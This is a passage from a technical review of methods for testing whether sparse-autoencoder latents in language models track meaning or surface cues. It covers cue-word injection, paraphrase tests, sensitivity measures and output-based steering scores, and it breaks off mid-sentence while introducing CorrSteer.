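$$c_n = c_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n, \qquad p(x_n \mid c_n) \propto \exp\langle x_n, c_n\rangle$$

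Here $c_n$ is the topic vector at word $n$, $\varepsilon_n$ is a small random change, and $x_n$ stands for both the word and its vector. The writer is more likely to choose words whose vectors align with the current topic. Adding up the changes since the start of the text gives

$$\langle x_n, c_n\rangle = \langle x_n, c_0\rangle + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle x_n, \varepsilon_i\rangle$$

The first term depends on the topic of the whole text, and the sum depends on local changes, which Wu and colleagues identify with linguistic patterns. A text of 200 words has one topic but 200 local changes. SAE training treats each token separately and has no term to separate the two kinds of information, so one latent may encode both. When a program collects the passages that activate such a latent most, they mainly reflect the frequent local patterns rather than the topic.

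The counting argument is weaker for a latent that encodes only a topic. The starting topic affects the choice of every word, so such a latent could be active on all 200 words, and its passages would share little except their subject. The argument also depends on the assumption that the local changes correspond to grammar and phrasing rather than, say, a shift to a related subject. It applies best to latents that mix topic and wording.

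The proposed remedy is to explain latents with words from a fixed vocabulary instead of passages from a corpus. Each word then counts once, however often people use it. For latent $j$, the method looks for the set of $M$ words that gives the most information about $C_j$, the knowledge that the latent encodes:

$$I_j = \arg\max_{V' \subset V,\ |V'| = M} \text{MI}(V'; C_j) = \arg\min_{V' \subset V,\ |V'| = M} H(C_j \mid V')$$

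$V$ is the vocabulary, MI is mutual information and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once the words are known. The two forms are equivalent because the total uncertainty about $C_j$ doesn't depend on the words chosen. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this method produced varied words for one subject, while the usual methods tended to repeat the same phrase. They then used the new explanations to choose latents for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training.

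A list of words is a poor way to describe a latent that depends on context. The latent for full stops after false statements, for example, has no characteristic word. The judge in *fmxcoders* would have trouble with it too, because the top tokens would all be punctuation marks and only two short passages could show that the latent depends on what comes before them.

### Information stored at punctuation marks

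The main objection to filtering by label is that a latent that fires on punctuation may represent something else, since the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models collect information about sentiment at commas, full stops and some nouns. In one experiment, the text stated a preference and then continued with irrelevant words. The researchers altered the model's activations at either the phrase stating the preference or the full stops, and measured the effect on the model's answer. With no irrelevant words, the effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrase. The ratio rose to 0.63 after 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 after 18 and 1.15 after 22, when the full stops had a larger effect than the phrase itself. In such a model, a latent for positive sentiment might fire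 mostly on full stops and be labelled as a latent for the ends of sentences.

Later work shows that this varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can still answer a question after the activations of chosen tokens are set to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, full stops and question marks were both sufficient and necessary, since performance stayed high when only those tokens kept their activations and fell dramatically when only they lost them. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. Where punctuation is sufficient but not necessary, the information is also present elsewhere, so a punctuation latent could still carry it, but deleting that latent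 would do less damage.

In chat models, the tokens between turns have a similar role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents the speaker when it answers as an assistant, plays a character or writes a story. They read latents at the pronouns "you" and "I" and at five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, the last being a newline just before the answer. After several filters, including one that reworded the prompts, 108 latents remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. The final newline accounted for 18, 83 and 90 of these.

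A judge that saw only the tokens would probably label a latent at this newline as "formatting". Danilov and colleagues instead based their labels on the effects of steering with each latent. They used 12 prompts to produce 72 steered texts per latent, half with the latent amplified and half with it suppressed. Qwen 3.7 Max compared these with 36 unsteered texts and described the change. A latent passed if the effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more of the six groups of prompts and steering directions. The researchers then inspected every remaining latent and wrote its label themselves.

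Many of the latents changed the tone of the text or introduced a subject, such as animals or heavy machinery. Some made a model that was playing a character behave like an assistant again. A few affected paragraphing, punctuation or grammar. So a latent's position at a newline doesn't show whether it is superficial.

### When a latent fires and what it does

A label can describe a latent's activations correctly and still be a poor guide to steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a latent in Qwen3 1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its top passages. The label refers to statements such as that the model is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the latent to a strength of +1000 eliminated them, although the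 label suggests that they would become more frequent. At +500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher.

Many of the samples at +500 were not fully coherent, so part of this effect could be damage to the text. A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence, because steering it at -200 replaced the model's disclaimers with a collective "we" and the text passed every coherence check. These two cases don't show how common such switches are. A search through the 50 top-ranked latents in the Qwen model found no other coherent example, largely because steering strong enough to change the style also degraded the text.

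Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three latents in the Qwen model together, with labels for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at -500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at that strength turned these texts into sentence frames filled with placeholder words, although nothing in their labels suggests a role in writing recipes. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations equally.

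Castillo and colleagues measured a similar mismatch on a larger scale. They matched one-sentence descriptions of concepts to the descriptions of their latent groups and compared the result with activation differences on text that showed each concept. The average cosine similarity was only 0.03, and a learned correction raised it to 0.41. So a search by label and a ranking by activation difference can select very different latents for the same concept. An SAE with easily labelled latents isn't necessarily good for steering either. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compares 90 SAEs on three language models and reports only a weak positive association between their interpretability scores and their usefulness for steering.

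### Running the check

A judge should not know which behaviour the study is about or how a latent ranked. If the prompt mentions backtracking, a latent for "wait" will look relevant to the judge. The researcher can mix the top-ranked latents with random ones of similar activation density and have the judge describe them all in the same way. If the judge then calls random latents semantic as often as selected ones, the selection did not favour semantic latents. Wang and colleagues blinded the judge in their census of high-level latents, and the *fmxcoders* prompt omits which type of crosscoder each latent came from.

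The examples should include typical activations as well as the strongest, for instance five passages each from the top, middle and bottom of the latent's active range. They also need enough text before the active token. Eighty characters is roughly one sentence, too little for a latent that summarises a paragraph or conversation.

Negative examples are most useful when they contain the same token as the positive examples. For a latent that fires on some full stops, the judge should also see full stops on which it doesn't fire. A judge can then use the resulting label to predict which of 20 new full stops activate the latent, when 10 of them do. Given the label "full stops", the judge would predict that all 20 activate it and get 10 right, no better than guessing. If the judge gets 18 right with "full stops after false statements", the latent depends on more than punctuation. It should then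 go on to further tests, even if its original label mentions only punctuation.

A person should then check random samples of both the kept and the rejected latents, without seeing the judge's decisions. Each group needs its own sample because the judge can make two kinds of mistake, keeping surface latents and rejecting useful ones. If 100 randomly chosen rejected latents include no mistakes, the error rate in that group is probably below 3 per cent. But Castillo and colleagues discarded 49,275 latents, so a 3 per cent error rate would mean losing almost 1,500 useful ones. For a study that needs only a few latents, it is safer to read examples for every high-ranking latent that the judge rejects.

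## Testing latents by inserting cue words and paraphrasing

Labels and example passages can only suggest what a latent responds to, because a behaviour and its usual wording occur together in natural text. Editing the text separates the two. If a latent responds to a cue word, inserting that word into unrelated text should activate the latent, and paraphrasing a passage to remove the word should deactivate it. Researchers have mainly used these tests on reasoning latents, after several teams reported finding them.

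### Latents found through reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning latents in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Such models often write words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" while working on a problem. The team compared how often each word occurs in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems, removed words common in books generally, and picked ten of the rest by hand.

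Their score, ReasonScore, compares a latent's activation near these ten words with its activation everywhere else:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the average activation of latent $i$ in a window from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average on all other tokens. Dividing by the sum over all latents turns each average into a share of the total. $H_i$ is the normalised entropy of the latent's activation over the ten words. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.7, so the first term is multiplied by 0.43 for a latent that responds equally to two of the ten words, and by zero for a latent that responds to only one. ReasonScore therefore rejects latents for a single cue word, but a latent for the whole list would score very well.

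Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring latents out of 65,536, read examples for each, and chose 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine latents raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than 2 points.

The paper's headline figures are a 2.2 per cent gain in performance and reasoning traces that are 20.5 per cent longer. Both come from MATH-500, but from different latents:

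| Latent used for steering | AIME 2024, per cent | MATH-500, per cent | GPQA Diamond, per cent | Tokens of reasoning on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |

Latent 4395 had the largest gain on MATH-500 but made the reasoning only about 5 per cent longer. Latent 16778 made it 20.5 per cent longer, with a gain of 0.8 points. Latent 61104 had the largest gain on the AIME mathematics competition, four problems out of 30, but shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks. The team picked the latents by their accuracy on MATH-500 and then reported results on the same benchmark, so the gains there are probably somewhat too high.

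Another experiment links the latents to reasoning training. The team trained an SAE on the base model, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning text, or with both. None of the 46 latents had a close match in the base model's SAE, and only 4 per cent had one after further training on reasoning text alone. With both changes, the figure was 51 or 60 per cent, depending on which came first. But reasoning training also changes how a model uses words like "perhaps", so latents for those words could appear at the same stage.

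### Inserting cue words into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a reasoning latent. It should be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It shouldn't respond to other text just because the text contains phrases that are common in reasoning. And it should stay active when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic. A contrast set tests only the first condition. For the second, they used token injection:

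1. Rank the latents by Cohen's d on 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 pieces of general web text, and keep the top 100.
2. For each latent, find the single tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, then do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
3. Insert some of these into web text in eight different ways. Four of them use three single tokens, for example by putting them at the start, scattering them or replacing random words. The others insert two-token or three-token sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
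4. Compare the latent's maximum activation on 500 edited and 500 unedited texts, again with Cohen's d, and classify the latent by the strongest of the eight effects.

The main experiments covered three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B and one layer of the Llama model that Galichin and colleagues studied. Pairing each of these seven layers with two sets of reasoning texts, one mathematical and one general, gave 14 configurations of 100 latents each.

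| Class | Strongest effect | Average share of latents, per cent | Range, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 44 | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26 | 10–55 |

The often-quoted range of 45 to 90 per cent covers the first three classes together. The weak effects are real but small. With 500 texts in each group, chance would put fewer than one latent in a hundred above 0.2 on any of the eight insertions. If activations followed a bell curve, then at a d of 0.2 the average edited text would activate the latent more strongly than 58 per cent of unedited texts, compared with 79 per cent at 0.8. The top 100 latents separated reasoning from web text with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so an insertion effect of 0.2 reproduces only a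 small part of the difference they were selected for.

For the configuration with the fewest responding latents, Ma and colleagues also report absolute activations. The average rose from 416.5 to 549.8 after insertion, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text, which they describe as parity. A few very active latents probably dominate that average, because the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text. Insertion closed 94 per cent of the gap to reasoning text in the average but only 36 per cent in the median.

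Insertion also had much less effect in the older Gemma 2 models. Only 1 to 8 per cent of their latents showed a large effect, and 43 to 56 per cent showed any effect at all. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the model families.

The paper reports no comparison in which unrelated tokens go into the same positions, and some latents might respond to any odd run of words at the start of a text. Inserting tokens there worked best for 70 per cent of latents in the one configuration where the team compared the eight methods. The test would also class some latents for concepts as token-driven. For example, inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" would presumably activate the bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, even though that latent responds to the bridge in several languages. This second problem matters less for reasoning, because inserting "therefore" into a text that contains no reasoning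 doesn't make it an argument.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on up to 20 of the context-dependent latents per configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a latent's top tokens and some of the reasoning passages that activated it most, with the activation at each token, and the model proposed a hypothesis about what the latent detects. In each round, it then wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and five that paraphrased the top reasoning passages but should not activate it.

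A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the latent's activation on it exceeds half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5 per cent of that maximum. The process stops after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classifies the latent as a genuine reasoning latent or not. It classified none of the 248 latents in the main experiments as genuine, and rejected 236 of them with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 latents examined in three other models.

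Latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B, for example, activated most strongly on answers to simple arithmetic questions, including one about a girl called Olivia who has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. Gemini concluded that the latent detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on the word "I". Gemini's texts without reasoning start with that phrase and describe wiping a table, unlocking a front door and putting on a coat. The latent's activation was about 677 on these texts, the same as on the arithmetic. It did not activate on one of the paraphrases with the same reasoning, which begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and adds the other 2 to get 9.

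This is good evidence that latent 4010 doesn't track arithmetic reasoning, although Gemini's description is a little too specific. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation on "I" can't depend on "need to", which comes after it. The latent may respond to "First, I" whatever follows. The example also shows that a "context-dependent" latent isn't necessarily semantic, since a fixed phrase activates this one even though token injection didn't reveal it.

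Other published counterexamples are less convincing. For latent 14872, a text meant to contain no reasoning describes someone working out whether their car tyres are properly inflated by looking up the recommended pressure and finding the tyre that looks low. That is everyday reasoning, so a reasoning latent ought to respond. For latent 491, the original text narrated a plan for answering a question, but one of the paraphrases only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. A reasoning latent could correctly stop activating when the plan is removed. Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and made the final decision, and the paper reports no human check of whether the paraphrases preserved the reasoning.

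### What a few counterexamples can show

Three counterexamples of each kind show that a latent makes mistakes, but not how often. The procedure allows 50 attempts at each kind. Suppose a latent tracks reasoning fairly well, wrongly responding to 10 per cent of the texts without reasoning and missing 10 per cent of the paraphrases. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least three successes in 50 would be 89 per cent for each kind and 79 per cent for both. Even with error rates of 5 per cent, the chance for both would be about one in five.

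Gemini usually needed far fewer attempts than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and about three quarters took one or two rounds, which is at most ten attempts of each kind. A latent with error rates of 10 per cent would fail that quickly less than 1 per cent of the time. So a writer who has seen what activates these latents can easily write text that they misclassify. But using a latent as a detector also requires knowing its error rate on ordinary text, which this procedure doesn't measure.

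The team also didn't run the tests on any latent already known to respond to meaning. Without this positive control, the result of zero out of 248 could mean either that none of the latents tracks reasoning or that the tests reject nearly every latent. Some latents might pass a test of this kind, since Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on longer spans of text and found a latent that often detects backtracking without cue words. Running that latent through Gemini's procedure would be a useful check.

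Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out latents that respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Their procedure would miss these because it doesn't apply the paraphrase test to latents that respond to inserted tokens. Information about reasoning could also be spread over many latents.

The model's activations do seem to contain such information. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 divide reasoning into spans and assign each to one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. They trained classifiers to recognise the operations. In Qwen3 8B, a classifier that used the model's activations reached an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier that used only the words. The activation-based classifier still reached 0.919 on spans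 containing vocabulary typical of a different operation.

A simpler classifier, which measured how far each span's activations pointed along the average direction for an operation, did equally well. This counts against applying the sparsity theorem to these operations, because the theorem assumes that only the cue has a direction of its own. However, GPT-5's labels matched the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 spans. Jeong and colleagues also didn't use an SAE, so their results can't show whether the information is spread over many latents or lost when an SAE reconstructs the activations.

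### How often similar text activates a latent

A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on text similar to the text that usually activates it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimates this by collecting 15 short passages that activate a latent and having GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them. The estimate is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. GPT-4.1-mini doesn't see a label for the latent, so a bad label can't affect the result.

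They tested this on an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but some with clear labels did not. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, individual scores are rough. A latent that fires on five of them could plausibly have a true rate from about 0.24 to 0.76.

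Tian and colleagues included the kind of controls that the reasoning study lacks. Human annotators compared 102 texts with passages that activated a latent, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the passages, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. They rated every text written for a different latent as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents rather than from badly written texts.

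A latent can have high sensitivity without being semantic. In the paper's illustration, the new texts for a watermelon latent all contain the word "watermelon", so a latent for the word would score as well as a latent for the fruit. A comma latent would score close to 1. The method also excludes rare latents and latents that don't reliably fire on short excerpts. Together, these two filters removed 79 per cent of the latents in this SAE, probably including some that depend on a long passage, as a latent for reasoning might.

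Paraphrases are a stricter test because they change the words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of latent $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

where $A_i(x)$ is 1 if the latent is active on text $x$, and $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$. They measured it for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations, using GPT-2 activations averaged over each text. In an SAE with 12,288 latents and a $K$ of 128, common latents had an average sensitivity of 0.956. Rare latents, which are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activation vectors, averaged only 0.585, and 0.467 on a larger set of paraphrases.

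Many of the rare latents became inactive because other latents took their places among the top 128. A small change in wording can push a latent just below the cutoff even if the model still represents the same meaning. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1 per cent became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. A latent that fails a paraphrase test may therefore be unstable rather than tied to surface features. But this instability explains few of the failures in the reasoning study, because Ma and colleagues started from the passages with the strongest activations.

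Common latents, however, can score well without responding to meaning. A latent that fires on 90 per cent of texts would score about 0.9 even if each paraphrase were swapped for an unrelated text. When Huang and colleagues compared true and mismatched paraphrases, the share of latents that stayed active was 0.690 with the true paraphrase, only 0.238 higher than with a mismatched one. A sensitivity score is therefore most informative when reported alongside the score for unrelated text.

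The two studies' results differ on how an SAE's size affects sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. They also found higher sensitivity when more latents were active at once. Huang and colleagues found that width made little difference for rare latents in GPT-2, while raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered their sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points. Both results could be right, because the SAEs worked differently and the latents were not equally common, but neither supports a general rule for choosing an SAE.

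### Measuring how much context a latent uses

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a test that needs no new text. They measure how strongly a small change to each earlier token would alter the latent's activation. If $x_t$ is the vector the model receives for token $t$, and $z(T)$ is the latent's activation at position $T$, the share of the influence that comes from token $t$ is

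$$p(t) = \frac{\lVert \partial z(T)/\partial x_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_{t' \le T}\lVert \partial z(T)/\partial x_{t'} \rVert_2^2}$$

The latent's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, $-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$, averaged over passages where it fires strongly. It is 0 if all the influence comes from one token, and 7 bits if 128 tokens contribute equally.

Nonlocality agrees moderately well with token injection. Latents with higher nonlocality tended to respond less to inserted tokens, with a rank correlation of $-0.46$. In random pairs of one context-dependent and one token-level latent, the context-dependent latent had higher nonlocality 73 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But a latent can use a lot of context and still be superficial. For example, a latent for numbered lists might have high nonlocality because it depends on line breaks and digits spread over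 a whole page.

Lin and colleagues also examined latents that another team had chosen, using a contrast set, to defend models against jailbreaks. Most of the latents that worked as a defence had low nonlocality and responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent. Someone reading their labels or steering results could easily have mistaken them for latents that recognise harmful requests.

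### Do steering gains show that a latent represents reasoning?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats evidence from steering separately from evidence from inserted cues and paraphrases. Steering can change how a model reasons, but cues and paraphrases can still undermine the claim that a latent represents reasoning in the abstract. Someone who believes in the reasoning latents could argue that they must have something to do with reasoning if steering with them raises test scores.

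Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction. Steering with a latent that detects "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, and the text that follows may then look more reflective only because the model already tended to reconsider after "wait". Xie's arithmetic results fit this explanation, since adding the word "Since" to the prompt worked about as well as steering with a latent. The ablation experiments by Galichin and colleagues also fit it, because they indicated that the ten words play a functional role in the model's reasoning. If the words themselves help, a latent that only makes them more likely could raise scores.

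The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues gives little evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning. They steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three latents at twice the latent's maximum activation. On AIME, accuracy fell from 26.7 per cent to 20.0 with one latent and 10.0 with another, and stayed the same with the third. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the two latents that lowered accuracy below that probably damaged the model's output, which could happen whether or not they represent reasoning.

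The experiment also doesn't contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues reported, because those came from a different model and different latents. Ma and colleagues applied token injection and Gemini's test to latents from the same SAE, and none of the 40 that reached Gemini passed. But they ranked the latents by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so they may have tested few or none of the 46.

A comparison with random latents is more informative. Lin and colleagues steered the same Llama model on MATH-500 and gained 4.6 percentage points with high-nonlocality latents, 3.8 with low-nonlocality latents and 3.6 with random ones. A latent chosen by ReasonScore did about as well as the high-nonlocality group. The high-nonlocality latents beat the random ones by only five problems out of 500, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which latents the team picked. The 2.2-point gain from latent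 4395 is smaller than the gain from random latents here. The two teams may have used different evaluation settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gain of that size is weak evidence that a latent represents reasoning.

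## Testing latents by their effect on the model's output

Inserted cue words and paraphrases show what makes a latent fire. Steering a model also requires knowing how the latent affects its output, since a latent can detect a pattern reliably but have almost no influence on what the model writes. Several teams therefore amplify candidate latents and measure how the model's predictions change. This test removes latents with little effect, but many surface latents pass it, because amplifying a comma latent, for example, can make the model much more likely to write commas.

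### Why a detector need not change the output

When a model processes the word "primary", its early layers have to represent that word, but its output has to predict the next one, which might be "school". An early latent for "primary" therefore records the input. If a researcher amplifies it at another position, the later layers may process that position as if it contained "primary", or the change may have no visible effect. Towards the end of the model, the activation vectors carry less information about the current token and more about the next one, so a latent there can directly raise the probability of particular words.

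The activation difference doesn't distinguish between these latents. In a contrast set about education, a latent that fires on "primary" could have the same score as one that makes the model write "teacher".

### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They start with the logit lens, a technique that treats a vector from inside the model as if it came from the last layer and reads off the tokens it would predict. For the decoder direction $d_j$ of latent $j$, this gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

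$$\ell(d_j) = W_U^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_j)$$

LN is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last activation vector into logits. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form a list $L_j$, which describes what the latent should make the model write.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the latent. For each of 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly, Arad and colleagues take the token with the highest activation. If $T_j$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

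$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_j : t \in L_j\}|}{|T_j|}$$

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," twice, once normally and once with the latent amplified. The amplification adds ten times the activation of the most active latent on that prompt. In each run, the researchers find the token from $L_j$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

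$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The rank hardly affects the score. A token in position $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, so the correction lowers $P$ by at most $1/|V|$, or about 0.000004 for Gemma 2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. The listed tokens are usually unlikely after a neutral prompt, so the output score is close to the highest probability any of them reaches under amplification.

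A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is an example of a pure detector. Its list consists of variants of "primary", and it has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at low strength doesn't change the continuation of "She saw a". At medium strength the model writes about a teacher, and at high strength it repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22, whose list consists of variants of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair, but steering too strongly makes the model repeat "hair".

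The "primary" latent affects the output by helping the model predict "school", but its output score is near zero because "school" isn't among the top tokens for its decoder direction. A low score can therefore mean that a latent works indirectly, through later layers.

The choice of layer affects how many latents pass a filter on output scores. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, input scores were low and output scores were high. In between, both were low. Many steering studies use the middle layers, where a filter on output scores would discard most latents, including any that change the model's behaviour through later layers.

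Few latents score high on both measures, and those that do can behave oddly. One has a list that starts with "contact" and includes "lenses". Steering with it makes the model repeat "lenses", which often follows "contact".

### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

In a test on the same two models, Arad and colleagues steered with each latent on 50 short openings and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in the next 20 tokens. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. A filter that removed latents with an output score below 0.01 discarded about 60 per cent of them and raised the average by around 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve the average, and the filter still helped in late layers alone. But the test is partly circular, because the output score and the success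 measure depend on the same 20 tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent check. It pairs written descriptions of concepts with individual latents from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the steered model answers ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for evaluation. A language-model judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

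| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Single latents, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean-difference vector, AxBench's result | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Written prompt, AxBench's result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract compares the filtered scores with AxBench's own results. Compared with the unfiltered latents in the same experiment, filtering raised scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Either explanation would also affect the comparison with the mean-difference vector, because they didn't rerun that method.

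The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average. Each concept has its own latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept, while the other methods' averages still include every concept. If 40 per cent of the concepts remained at layer 20 with an average of 0.546, and the rest had averaged 0.124, the average over all of them would still be 0.293. The filter would only have identified the concepts for which steering already worked, without improving steering for any concept.

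That is still useful to a researcher who has several candidate latents for one behaviour and wants to try the most promising first. Computing the output score takes about six seconds per latent, or ten minutes for a shortlist of 100. A fair test of this use would give each method the same concepts and let the output score choose among several latents for each concept.

### Change in next-token confidence

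*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* proposes a measure that doesn't need a list of expected tokens. It compares how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are before and after amplification. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest probabilities, then

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}$$

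The experiments use $k = 1$, so only the most likely token matters. If amplification raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C_1$ is $-1.39$ with natural logarithms. Latents with a large positive or negative $\Delta C_1$ are candidates.

On a version of the AxBench test with 100 concepts per SAE, this selection did better than the output score:

| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
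|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

From these averages, the gain over the output score is 41, 37 and 13 per cent, which doesn't match the 52.52 per cent in the abstract. The comparison also somewhat favours the new measure, because the researchers tried subsets of different sizes, some with only a few latents, and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

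Interpretability and steering performance were weakly correlated across this study's 90 SAEs (Kendall's tau = 0.298). Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the more interpretable latents also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how well a clear label predicts the effect of an individual latent.

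### Why a comma latent passes

A latent whose decoder direction promotes commas could raise the probability of a comma to 0.9 after almost any word. Its output score would be close to 0.9, and the model's confidence would change sharply. Both tests would rank it above a backtracking latent that promotes no single word but changes what the model does over several sentences. The tests select latents that affect the output, whether or not the effect is the one the researcher wants.

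Benchmarks like AxBench don't correct for this, because they use the latent's description as the goal. The concepts in the study of 90 SAEs include the words "from" and "based". A latent that makes the model use "from" more often can get a high concept rating, even though it would be a surface latent in a study of honesty or reasoning. A test can exclude such latents only if it measures the behaviour under study.

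### Selecting latents by correct answers

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, build the task into the selection. The model answers a set of questions, and for each latent they compute the correlation between its activation on the generated tokens and whether the answer was correct:

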